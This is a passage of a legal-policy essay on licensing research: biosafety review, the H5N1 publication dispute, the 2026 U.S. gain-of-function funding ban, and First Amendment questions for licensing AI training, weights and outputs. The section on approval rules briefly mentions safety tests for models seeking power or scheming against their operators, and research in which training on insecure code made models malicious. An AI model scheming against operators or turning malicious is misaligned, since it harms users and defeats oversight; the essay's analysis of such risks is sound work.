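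The early guidelines also show that review can be relaxed as evidence improves. The feared epidemics did not occur, and from 1978 NIH loosened its rules and exempted a growing share of experiments. Officials gave up much of their control, even though reviewers may have strong reasons to be cautious.

### The bird flu papers

The best-known modern dispute was about publication. In 2011 two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch the same flu viruses as people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily from person to person.

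The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to examine the manuscripts. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the board had no legal power over publication. In December 2011 it recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the papers without details that could help someone misuse the research. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, the board's chair said the likely harm of full publication outweighed the benefit, but the board did not want to withhold the details from people with a legitimate need for them.

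The board then learned of more H5N1 work nearing publication and considered recommending a voluntary halt to publishing it, according to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* (2012). In January about 40 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in the experiments themselves, but it lasted a year.

In March 2012, after an international meeting and revisions to both papers, the board reversed its advice. It voted unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. According to Ram, the board explained that new evidence had shown how knowledge of specific mutations might improve international surveillance. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

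The reversal is a good argument against letting officials forbid publication. A binding order in December would have suppressed the details because of a judgment that the board abandoned within four months. The reversal does not prove that the first judgment was unreasonable, since the board had revised papers and more information when it changed its position.

The board also considered the problem very late. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* points out that the board had proposed a framework for overseeing such research in 2007 and was still waiting for an official response when the manuscripts arrived. By then the viruses existed, and withholding a few paragraphs could not reduce the chance that one would escape. If a committee had reviewed the plans first, the government might have had less reason to interfere with the papers. Holtcamp (2012), in *One Study, Two Paths*,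 reports that on March 29, in the middle of the dispute, the White House issued a policy on research with both beneficial and harmful uses.

The Dutch government went further than the American one. It told Fouchier that he needed a license under European rules to send his manuscript to *Science* in Washington, because doing so would export sensitive technology. He applied under protest and received the license in April 2012. His employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, challenged the requirement. A Dutch court upheld it in 2013, but an appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether scientists need a license to publish. It reasoned that the center no longer had a sufficient legal interest in the case because Fouchier had received his license.

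This case fits the comparison with Milton's licensers much better than any biosafety committee does, because a scholar had asked an official for permission to send words to a publisher. The export rules exempted "basic scientific research," meaning work that seeks new knowledge and is not mainly directed at a practical aim, but the first court thought Fouchier's work had a practical aim. Purpose can be an awkward test even when it favors the scientist, because the same search for general knowledge that could have freed the paper from licensing under the export rules subjects a project to review under the Common Rule.

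### Who has called such review unconstitutional

Hamburger's 2004 article is about review boards for human subjects research, and he accepts that the government may license dangerous activities. Citing the article as an argument that biosafety committees violate the First Amendment would be a mistake.

*The Limits of Government Regulation of Science* (Kraemer and Gostin, 2012) is the most direct constitutional analysis of the bird flu dispute. It concludes that the government's request to the journals was lawful because the journals could refuse it. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* had refused a similar request in 2005, when HHS asked it not to publish a mathematical model of botulism in the milk supply. Kraemer and Gostin add that the government "could have violated the First Amendment" if it had used the law or threats to funding to compel the journals to withhold the papers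 or the researchers to stop their work.

Kraemer and Gostin also question grant conditions that require researchers to submit unclassified findings for review before publication, relying on the 1991 Stanford decision against NIH. *Biotechnology, Bioterrorism & the First Amendment*, a 2012 post on the website of the law review MTLR, likewise concludes from that case that the government may decline to fund a study but needs a compelling reason to restrain the findings of one it funds. However, a single trial judge decided the case, and the Supreme Court's rulings on funding conditions are mixed, as Kraemer and Gostin acknowledge.

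They accept restrictions on people who received classified information under a security clearance. But they worry that officials could then silence scientists simply by relabeling unclassified information as classified. They think a court should ask whether the information poses a genuine risk and whether a milder measure would work.

They want institutions to review risky biological research before it begins, through committees modeled on the biosafety committees and with clear federal standards, because they think this would protect science better than controls on publication. Their remark about compelling researchers to stop goes further than the rest of their argument, because the precedents they discuss concern publication and they do not explain why halting laboratory work would restrain speech.

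Under McDonald's theory, a court would not directly scrutinize an order to stop an experiment, and under Ram's it would do so only if the government issued the order to suppress knowledge. Davidson comes closest to a general objection, but preventing an epidemic would probably count as the compelling interest he requires. None of these writers argues that the Constitution forbids a committee from checking, before work starts, how a dangerous microbe will be contained.

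Another objection to Kraemer and Gostin is that complying with a request from NIH may not be voluntary. A virologist who depends on NIH grants has good reason to cooperate, even if nobody threatens her. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously confirmed that officials may try to persuade private parties to suppress speech but may not coerce them into doing so. No evidence has emerged that NIH threatened Fouchier, Kawaoka or the journals, so its request was probably lawful under that rule.

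### From a funding pause to a funding ban

After 2012 the American debate moved from the publication of papers to the experiments themselves. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Most of it is harmless, but some could make a germ spread more easily or kill more people. In 2014 a mistake at a federal laboratory may have exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax. A few months later, in October, the government paused its funding for studies that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals, and asked scientists with other funding to stop such studies voluntarily.

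The government ended the pause in December 2017. HHS then sent proposals to a review panel if officials reasonably expected the work to make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous. The panel reviewed only a few projects, and critics complained that it worked largely in secret. In May 2024 the White House announced a broader policy that made researchers and their institutions responsible for identifying risky work early.

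That policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and the White House science office to replace the policy within 120 days. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists the May and June 2025 notices in which the agency announced how it would carry out the order. NIH suspended 40 projects that year, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *Why New US Rules on High-Risk Pathogen Research Are Controversial* (2026). About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

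The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated July 20 and came more than ten months late. It bars federal agencies from funding dangerous gain-of-function research. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls this the first explicit prohibition.

The ban covers projects that meet two conditions. First, the project must aim at, achieve, or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, which include making a germ more harmful, helping it spread, weakening a vaccine's protection against it, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct one. Second, the project must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences," such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals. The earlier dual-use policies of 2012 and 2014 used lists of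 agents, but this one covers any biological agent that meets the definition.

An agency can still fund a project that only might meet the definition, after a new federal review body has examined it. The researcher and a committee at her institution first write a risk-benefit assessment and a plan for keeping the work outside the ban. The review body then makes a recommendation, within 90 days where practicable. It can also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers said their work raised no such concern.

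The policy has stronger penalties than the Common Rule. An institution that breaks it may lose its current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. New grants must also state that compliance matters to the government's decision to pay. That wording comes from the False Claims Act, under which someone who knowingly makes a false claim can owe the government three times its losses.

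The old suspension remains in force until agencies issue guidance and set up the review process. The policy called for the review body by mid-October 2026 and institutional committees by mid-January 2027. It gives two deadlines for the agencies' guidance, 120 days in one passage and 180 in another.

Scientists objected mainly to the policy's breadth and vagueness. The American Society for Microbiology said the policy would hamper the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, quotes Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls. He thought the policy could be too permissive or too restrictive, depending on how officials carried it out. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins thought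 its purpose was to chill infectious-disease research in general.

Vaccine research illustrates Lipsitch's concern. Scientists often adapt a human virus to infect mice so that they can test a vaccine. This changes which species the virus infects, one of the seven outcomes, so the need for review depends on whether the result could seriously harm society. A cautious university may send the project for review, or drop it, even if an expert would consider the danger remote.

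The Risky Research Review Act, a bill that Senator Rand Paul introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, would give review a firmer legal basis by creating an independent board to examine high-risk life-science proposals. Agencies could not fund such research without the board's approval, whereas the body created by the 2026 policy only makes recommendations. The bill would still govern federal spending and would not require privately funded laboratories to seek a license.

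### Whether naming the organism answers the objection

The select-agent rules largely avoid Hamburger's objection to rules triggered by the search for knowledge. Anyone who wants to make anthrax resistant to certain drugs needs approval, whether or not the purpose is research. The government also has an obvious interest in preventing an outbreak that is unrelated to anyone's ideas, so a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny at most.

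NIH's proposed new rules are less even-handed. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), issued in August, contains a draft policy that would replace the guidelines and cover all biomedical laboratory research involving biohazards, including germs that nobody has engineered, at any institution that receives NIH money. Suppose a hospital technician grows salmonella from a patient's sample to choose an antibiotic, and a scientist upstairs grows the same strain to study how it causes disease. The policy would cover only the scientist. NIH could reply that research tends to involve larger quantities and less familiar procedures, and that other rules already govern hospital laboratories. This unevenness is a weaker constitutional objection than it would be for interviews, because growing bacteria is conduct rather than speech, but the draft does bring back the purpose test that Hamburger criticizes.

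Although the 2026 funding ban names biological agents, officials could use it to stop a study because of what the study would reveal. The ban directs researchers to consider "informational" and "epistemic" risks as well as biological ones, and it counts information hazards, meaning knowledge that someone could misuse, among the possible harms to society. A researcher's safety plan may include warning journals before she submits a paper.

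Suppose the review body advises against two experiments on the same virus. It objects to the first because the altered virus might infect a laboratory worker and then her family. The second could be done safely, but the body fears that terrorists would learn from the results. Ram's test would require a court to examine the second decision closely because, while the first is about physical danger, the second is meant to keep people from learning something.

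The government can probably refuse to fund research either because a pathogen might escape or because the findings might be dangerous, since it has no general duty to pay for research. The difference between these reasons would matter much more under a law that covered private laboratories, an option that the U.S. Government says a working group will explore. Ordinary safety principles could justify such a law if it aimed to prevent an escape. A law that aimed to prevent dangerous findings might also be justified, but the government would need stronger evidence and would have to explain why it could not control access to the dangerous materials instead.

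The ban does not cover purely computational work, unless it involves foreign entities on a government list. Under the policy, a scientist may design a dangerous virus on a computer, but agencies may not pay her to make it. This follows the line between speech and conduct quite closely, although a detailed design could help someone else do the physical work.

### What is known about the committees' work

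Kraemer and Gostin, citing a National Research Council study, report that biosafety committees have generally been considered successful. This judgment describes the committees' reputation and does not measure how many accidents they prevent. As with ethics boards, nobody has compared similar work with and without review. The calculation that favored reviewing a pathogen experiment assumed that reviewers would catch 30 percent of dangerous projects, but no study has established the actual rate.

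Some of the evidence is discouraging. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked hundreds of biosafety committees for their minutes. Many sent nothing useful, and some apparently seldom met. The group's later requests helped expose a case at Texas A&M University, where a worker had caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, from a select agent in 2006. The law required the university to report the infection immediately, but despite registration and inspections it did not do so for more than a year. Federal officials suspended its select-agent research in 2007, and the university later paid a $1 million penalty.

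Openness has improved since then. Institutions must publish the minutes of committee meetings held since June 2025, with some redactions. The August draft would also require them to post all incident reports online, including minor ones that they need not send to NIH, according to NIH's (2026) comparison of the old and new rules. Researchers could use these records to study how committees decide and how often accidents happen, but the records would be incomplete if publication made staff reluctant to report mistakes.

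The draft would also let one member or a small group approve some lower-risk work on the committee's behalf, which the current guidelines forbid. Committees could then spend more time on dangerous experiments. The overloaded board at Johns Hopkins that approved Ellen Roche's asthma study shows why that extra time matters. A laboratory would still need NIH approval the first time it wanted to lower the containment for a group 3 or group 4 agent.

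Better committees cannot close the gaps in what the rules cover. The current guidelines apply to engineered genetic material, so they do not cover work with natural tuberculosis bacteria, which are not select agents either. Many universities review such work anyway. The draft would require review at institutions with NIH funding, but it could not bind companies without that funding.

In December 2022, a city code officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside she found an unlicensed laboratory with hundreds of mice and containers labeled with the names of dangerous pathogens. The business sold medical test kits and had no federal research grant, so a grant condition could not have required it to consult a biosafety committee.

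The government has left a similar gap in its checks on companies that make DNA to order. Screening can reveal that a customer is trying to buy genetic material from a dangerous germ. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees* explains that the current policy covers scientists with federal funding and that Congress would have to extend coverage to everyone else. The government likewise only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow its gain-of-function rules, though it warns that those that don't may find it harder to get money later. A company that wants no federal money and avoids select agents can therefore alter many pathogens without approval from any federal committee, though in Cambridge it would still need a city permit.

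## Whether licensing AI models would license speech

It is harder to say where speech ends and conduct begins at an AI company than in a virology lab, because the company works mostly with text and numbers rather than with things that can infect people. Its researchers read and write papers about how to train models, and its engineers turn the ideas into code. In a training run, thousands of chips adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model is good at predicting the next piece of text in a vast collection of writing. Further training rewards the kinds of answers the company wants. The company can publish the weights, so that anyone with enough computing power can run the model, or it can keep them on its own machines and let customers send questions and receive the model's replies, called outputs.

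A licensing law could require permission at any of these stages, and the First Amendment may apply differently to each.

### Papers and code

Research papers are the easiest to classify as speech. A paper on a new training method consists of words and equations that scientists write for one another, and even McDonald, who finds no constitutional right to do research, treats publishing the results as protected expression. Such a paper is still speech if the method is dangerous, although the danger is the best argument for restricting it and may give the government a strong reason to act.

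Code is harder to classify as speech because people can read it and computers can run it. American courts faced this problem in the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a license to export it. Posting a program on the internet could count as exporting it.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, and a paper describing it. The State Department refused permission for both, as Rozenshtein (2024) recounts in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. Bernstein sued and won. The trial court compared code to mathematical and musical notation, and extended protection even to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states,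 agreed only about source code, the version that programmers write and read. It reasoned that cryptographers express ideas in source code much as economists do in graphs.

The panel also objected to the licensing procedure because officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadline applied once an application reached the President, and applicants had no meaningful access to a court. The Supreme Court had warned against the same defects in *Freedman*. But the *Bernstein* opinion does not bind any court today, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case. The dispute ended before they ruled, with Bernstein free to post his work.

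In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court considered a challenge to the same export rules by Peter Junger, a law professor. Officials had told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code without a license, but would need one to export it electronically. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that judges must also consider what the code can do, and sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the rules were valid.

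*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) shows what that second point can mean. Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, and the movie studios sued him. The court accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the law targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs, not any information it conveyed to a reader. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) cites later decisions with similar outcomes, including cases about files for 3D-printed guns and exports of nuclear simulation software.

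Corley did not need anyone's permission before he posted the program, so his case has little bearing on licensing. In a closer precedent from 2000, the same court let the government require a company to register when its program gave customers instructions on when to buy and sell currency futures. The company expected customers to follow the instructions mechanically, and the court did not think such instructions were speech in the usual sense.

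The code that trains a language model has roughly as good a claim to protection as Snuffle. Engineers write it, discuss it and learn similar techniques in graduate courses, so Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects it, though perhaps less strongly when it is a company's private property. The opposing argument is that such code is a set of instructions. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, notes that courts have let the government punish people for spreading instructions on tax evasion, drug-making and contract killing, often under intermediate scrutiny. But those instructions helped people commit crimes, and training a model is not a crime. To restrict training code, a government would first have to explain what harm the code does.

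### Weights

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the reasoning in *Bernstein* counts against protecting weights. Source code is speech when people use it to explain ideas to each other, but hardly anyone uses weights that way. Weights mainly tell a machine how to turn an input into an output. To illustrate this, he prints a short program that builds a toy model next to the model's weights. A beginner in Python could follow the program, while the weights are a block of numbers that would mean nothing to an expert.

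In 2024 he joined the law professors Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield in defending SB 1047, a California bill that would have required precautions against catastrophic misuse of the largest models. The governor later vetoed it. Their Lawfare article, *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, argues that model weights are almost never anyone's expression because no human writes them and no human can read them. Leading experts had needed months and a great deal of computing just to begin interpreting a medium-sized model. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) likewise classifies sharing weights as conduct.

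Researchers do learn from weights, and a scientist who downloads a model to study it might say she learns more from the weights than from any paper. Orin Kerr, another legal scholar, answered this kind of argument when he criticized *Junger*. He observed that the best way to explain a padlock is to hand someone the padlock, and that kicking a person in the shins is an excellent way to convey the idea of kicking a person in the shins. If a thing counted as speech because it conveyed information about itself, all conduct would count as speech.

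Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. Someone might publish weights as a protest against AI regulation, and a court would then apply the draft-card test from *O'Brien*. A rule that kept people from using models at all might also violate their rights, just as the government could not ban the sale of a video game merely because players cannot read its object code. He thinks the second exception seldom matters for weights, because most people use models that run on a company's computers.

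Paradis, a lawyer who also teaches at Columbia, reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that a language model's weights are data representing an enormous body of human speech, and that unreadable speech is still speech. Nobody can read the pits in a compact disc, but the government cannot ban an album for that reason. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a player reproduces the song a musician recorded, while a model produces text that nobody wrote. Paradis admits that weights are much further removed from their source, but says the Supreme Court has never required speech to convey an intelligible idea. The Court protects instrumental music, for example.

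His stronger argument is that choosing what to include is a form of speech. The editor of an anthology is exercising free speech even if she wrote none of the poems, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) a majority of the Supreme Court said much the same of social media companies that use algorithms to choose which posts to show. AI companies also choose what goes into their models. A model trained only on transcripts from Fox News would answer political questions very differently from one trained only on MSNBC, and a law against either choice would be censorship.

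But this argument is stronger for protecting the choice of training text than for protecting the weights. A rule against publishing weights that could help a novice make nerve gas would apply whichever channel the developer preferred. It would interfere with the choice of text only if developers had to remove particular material, such as toxicology papers, to comply.

Paradis would therefore give weights more protection than training code, while Mark and Scher would do the reverse. The Supreme Court has not ruled on either, so a legislature cannot safely rely on one side's view.

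### Training

Like a printing press, a training run expresses nothing to an onlooker. The Star Chamber's decree of 1637 controlled presses by limiting the number of master printers to twenty. A modern government that limited who could run a press would violate the First Amendment even if it never reviewed what was printed.

This is probably the best argument for protecting training, and the Supreme Court's ruling against Minnesota's tax on newspaper ink supports it. Paradis similarly says that laws aimed at the size or development of language models should face strict scrutiny.

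Whether a licensing law would license speech depends on what triggers it. A rule that applied only to models trained on human writing would single out a tool for producing speech. A compute threshold, which applies above a set amount of computation, would also cover models that forecast the weather or predict how proteins fold. Most of the affected companies might be building language models, but a general fire code also applies to newspapers without becoming a press law. The threshold would also avoid Hamburger's objection to the Common Rule, because it would apply equally to companies seeking profit and scientists seeking knowledge.

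### Outputs

*AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (Salib, 2024) argues that an AI model's outputs are no one's protected speech, although they seem the part of a model most likely to qualify because they often consist of ordinary sentences. Salib considers each possible speaker. The developers didn't write the reply and usually know nothing about its subject. He compares them to a parent, whose child's remarks are not the parent's own. The user asked a question because she wanted an answer she didn't have. The model has no constitutional rights. The company has speech rights only on behalf of the people in it, so words that none of them spoke are not its protected speech.

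Other scholars disagree with at least one of these steps. According to Salib, Eugene Volokh and two co-authors think outputs are often the developer's speech, while Cass Sunstein thinks they are the user's. Mark and Scher also think they are the user's speech. They argue that a person who prompts a model to write a campaign leaflet means to say something, even if the model words it in a way she did not expect. This is convincing for the leaflet, but less so for an AI agent that sends hundreds of messages its user never sees.

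*AI + 1A*, Barthold's (2026) paper for the think tank TechFreedom, starts instead with the reader's rights. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The decision rested on the American addressee's right to read the magazine, whatever rights its Chinese publishers had. Barthold argues that a person likewise has a right to read what a model writes and judge it for herself, and that the government can't get around this right by putting pressure on the supplier. In 1959 the Court reversed the conviction of a Los Angeles bookseller under an ordinance that punished him for stocking an obscene book even if he didn't know what was in it. Booksellers facing that risk would have stocked only books they had inspected, leaving the public with less to read.

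Salib accepts that readers have an interest in AI outputs, but thinks the Constitution protects that interest less when the speaker has no rights. Precedent is divided. In 1972 the Supreme Court acknowledged that American professors had an interest in hearing Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, but still let the government refuse him a visa for a reason the Court barely examined. Barthold thinks that case favors neither side. Courts give officials unusual freedom over immigration, so the propaganda case is probably the better guide to a rule about what Americans may read at home.

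Barthold also argues that developers act as editors, since they choose the training data, decide which answers to reward and limit what the model will discuss. In early 2024 Google's Gemini produced images of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings. People blamed Google for the slant, and Google changed the system. This weakens Salib's view that a developer has no more control over a model than a parent has over a child. Still, a newspaper editor can read an article before printing it, whereas Google does not read each reply. Developers choose a model's tendencies but seldom its sentences, so Barthold's argument is strongest against laws that would dictate those tendencies.

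One federal judge has doubted that AI outputs are speech. A teenager in Florida killed himself after long exchanges with a chatbot made by Character Technologies, and his mother sued. In 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model were speech. She relied on a separate opinion in *Moody*, in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when an AI decides what content to remove. Barthold thinks Conway was plainly wrong, and answers the argument that a chatbot is merely a product by noting that a book is a product too. The parties settled, so no higher court reviewed her decision.

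The two sides are closer on safety laws than their papers' titles suggest. Salib and his co-authors, writing on SB 1047, agree that courts should strike down a law against AI systems that criticize the government. Paradis, on the other side, thinks existing doctrine would support a law against AI systems that give instructions for making illegal drugs. They disagree mainly about how much evidence the government would need and about laws that fall between these two examples.

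### Approval with safeguards

Mark and Scher, who work at two AI safety organizations, advise legislators to assume that courts will give AI strong protection and to write laws that could survive it. They examine one policy that would require a company to get approval before training a model, publishing its weights or selling access to it, and another that would let the government classify AI research as secret.

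They think approval rules could survive even if models are speech, provided that the law includes procedural safeguards like those in *Freedman*, such as making the government justify each refusal. That requirement conflicts with the kind of approval they describe, since their examples include the FDA and the Federal Aviation Administration, which make a company prove that its drug or aircraft is safe. Under *Freedman*, an agency could not refuse a model merely because the developer had failed to resolve the agency's doubts, unless a court first decided that the scheme was not aimed at speech. Even with the right procedures, the agency would need a lawful reason to refuse. Maryland could ban obscene films under *Freedman* because obscenity has no constitutional protection, and an AI regulator would need a similar category of unprotected speech or a reason strong enough to pass strict scrutiny.

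If the safety tests are content-neutral, intermediate scrutiny would apply and the agency would not need the full set of *Freedman* safeguards. Mark and Scher suggest that many of the tests are content-neutral because they check for dangerous behavior, such as a model seeking power or scheming against its operators. Courts have counted highway safety and saving energy as important interests under intermediate scrutiny, so preventing a catastrophe should qualify easily.

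Other tests are harder to describe that way. An examiner finds out whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon by asking it and reading the answer. Mark and Scher accept that the answer could count as speech and the rule as content-based. Safety training can also change a model in ways nobody intended. They cite an experiment in which training models to write insecure code made their answers malicious in unrelated conversations, and research suggesting that safety training can worsen political bias. A developer might therefore have to change the opinions a model expresses to pass a test that had nothing to do with politics.

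Even then, they think the government could sometimes win. It would have to define the dangerous information precisely, perhaps by borrowing from the risk categories OpenAI and Anthropic already use. To establish a compelling interest, they rely on the 2010 ruling that upheld the ban on support for terrorist groups even though the government had not shown that an attack was imminent. They expect judges to find this reasoning easier to apply to biological weapons than to humans losing control of AI.

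The terrorism case may help less than they hope. The Court stressed that the ban covered only help that was given to the groups or coordinated with them, and that people could still say what they liked independently. Publishing weights for everyone is closer to independent speech, even if terrorists are among those who download them. The government's better argument is the one from *Corley*, that it is restricting what the weights do.

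Mark and Scher see slow administration as the largest obstacle to approval rules. They conclude that no existing agency has the power to restrict frontier models generally, so Congress would have to grant that power. The agency that received it would have to keep rewriting its tests as models changed. White House review of a major rule can take up to 90 days before public comment and another 90 afterward, and getting permission to collect new information from companies can take about 208 days. Mark and Scher want Congress to waive many of these steps. That would help the agency keep up, but outsiders would have less chance to object to a standard that was vague or favored a political view.

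### Secret research

Classifying AI research would be much harder to defend, because the government would be stopping people from publishing papers. The precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it ("born secret"), even if that person has never worked for the government. A similar rule for AI could require a professor to get an idea declassified before publishing it, which is almost exactly what Hamburger means by licensing.

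Mark and Scher call this a classic prior restraint. They would expect the government to show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage," a phrase from Justice Potter Stewart's separate opinion in the Pentagon Papers case. The judge in the hydrogen bomb case against *The Progressive* thought the government had met that standard, but no higher court reviewed his order. He also knew how destructive a hydrogen bomb is, whereas Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. They found no clear precedent for a restraint based on a speculative danger, however large.

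Secrecy would also be hard to enforce. Nuclear weapons require materials that few people can get, so most readers could do little with a leaked design, but a leaked training method might be useful to anyone who can rent enough chips. Prosecutors often avoid trials over leaks because the evidence could reveal more secrets, which helps explain why courts have said so little about whether born secrecy is constitutional.

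### California's disclosure law

The first significant ruling on a law about AI training concerns a disclosure requirement, not a licensing requirement. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI that Californians can use to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including who owns the data, how much there is, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information. Elon Musk's company xAI asked a federal court to block enforcement, arguing that the law compelled it to speak.

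Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request on March 4, 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his opinion. He reasoned that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help customers compare products. Someone choosing a model for medical questions, for instance, may want to know whether its developer trained it on medical data. He then applied a form of intermediate scrutiny, which requires the state to directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, but he saw "a distinct possibility" that it eventually would, because evidence might show that the summaries were of little use to consumers.

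xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18. It had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

Even a final victory for California would leave the main licensing questions open. A company that posts its summary can train any model, and Bernal did not have to decide whether training, weights or outputs are speech. He also stressed that nothing in the law suggested a plan to censor models because of their data, so his reasoning would not support a law that contained such a plan.

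Whether the paperwork for a license would raise First Amendment problems probably depends on what it asks for. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that courts are more likely to uphold laws that demand facts than laws that demand judgments on contested subjects. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that online services assess the risk of children seeing harmful content, even though the reports would have gone to the state attorney general in confidence. Keeping a license application private therefore may not solve the problem. A regulator could probably ask how many chips a company plans to use and how it will guard the model's weights. Asking the company to judge which of its model's opinions are harmful would be much riskier legally.

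### What a training license would reach

Suppose Congress required a license for every training run above a compute threshold but left papers and code alone. A researcher could still publish a new method, post the code, test it on a small model and criticize the threshold. But she could not train a model above the threshold without a license. The law would directly control only the training run, but blocking a run would also prevent the weights and outputs it would have produced.

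Whether that amounted to licensing speech would depend largely on why the agency refused a license. If it refused because thieves could easily steal the weights, its reason would have nothing to do with expression. If it refused because the model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the refusal would be harder to classify. Salib would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, while Paradis would apply strict scrutiny to a rule aimed at the model itself. If the agency could refuse because a model might spread misinformation or favor one party, it would be doing to models what Milton's licensers did to manuscripts.

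Licensing a model's release would give officials better evidence of danger than licensing its training, but also far more opportunity to censor. An official who reviews a training run in advance has no outputs to read and must rely on the company's plans, its security and the behavior of earlier models. She would find it difficult to suppress a particular opinion or to tell how dangerous the new model will be. Once training is over, she can prompt the model and read its answers.

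## Government approval of AI training and release

A law requiring approval for AI models has to specify which models trigger review, at what stage a company must stop and wait for a decision, who reviews the model, what standard they apply, how long they have, and where a company can appeal if it loses. Two systems that both "license AI" can have little in common because they differ on these choices.

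A regulator could require approval before a company trains an AI model, before its own staff use it, before selected customers get it, or before it goes on general sale. Mark and Scher offer nuclear power as one pattern for AI. A utility needs a permit before it builds a reactor and a license before it runs one. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memo written while President Biden's 2023 AI order was in force, separates permission to create a model from permission to spread it. It concludes that a full system covering both would almost certainly need a new law from Congress.

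### Licensing proposals and disclosure laws

In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a Senate subcommittee an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licenses. That September, the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a short outline for a law. It would require developers of advanced general-purpose models, and of AI for risky uses such as facial recognition, to register with an independent body. The body would license them if they tested models before release, managed the risks and reported incidents.

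Markus Anderljung and colleagues had made a more cautious case that July, in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable, and that abilities spread quickly once others copy or steal a model. They proposed starting with safety standards and a duty to report to the government. They would consider requiring a license to release a frontier model widely, and perhaps to develop one, but only for the most dangerous work and where milder rules looked inadequate. Altman had turned against the idea by May 2025, when he told another Senate committee that requiring approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

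Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a narrower bill in September 2025. It would bar a developer from releasing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) unless the developer took part in a Department of Energy evaluation program and handed over the information officials requested. A developer who violated the rule would owe at least $1 million a day. Officials would test the model, collect evidence and propose permanent rules to Congress, but the bill would not let them refuse a release because of the test results.

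California enacted SB 53 the same month, a year after its governor vetoed SB 1047. Developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report when they release a new one, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks they see in their internal use of models. These larger developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But they can release a model without the state's permission, even one that state officials consider dangerous, as long as they have followed their published plan and reported truthfully.

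### A voluntary review

President Trump canceled Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. His White House began to reconsider after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company withheld it from the public. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reports that by May the White House was weighing a formal review of new models, though some officials wanted the government to see them first without being able to block them. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes a draft order that allowed 90 days for review. Trump put off signing an order in May because he feared it would slow American companies. His former AI adviser David Sacks dropped his opposition once the review limit fell to 30 days.

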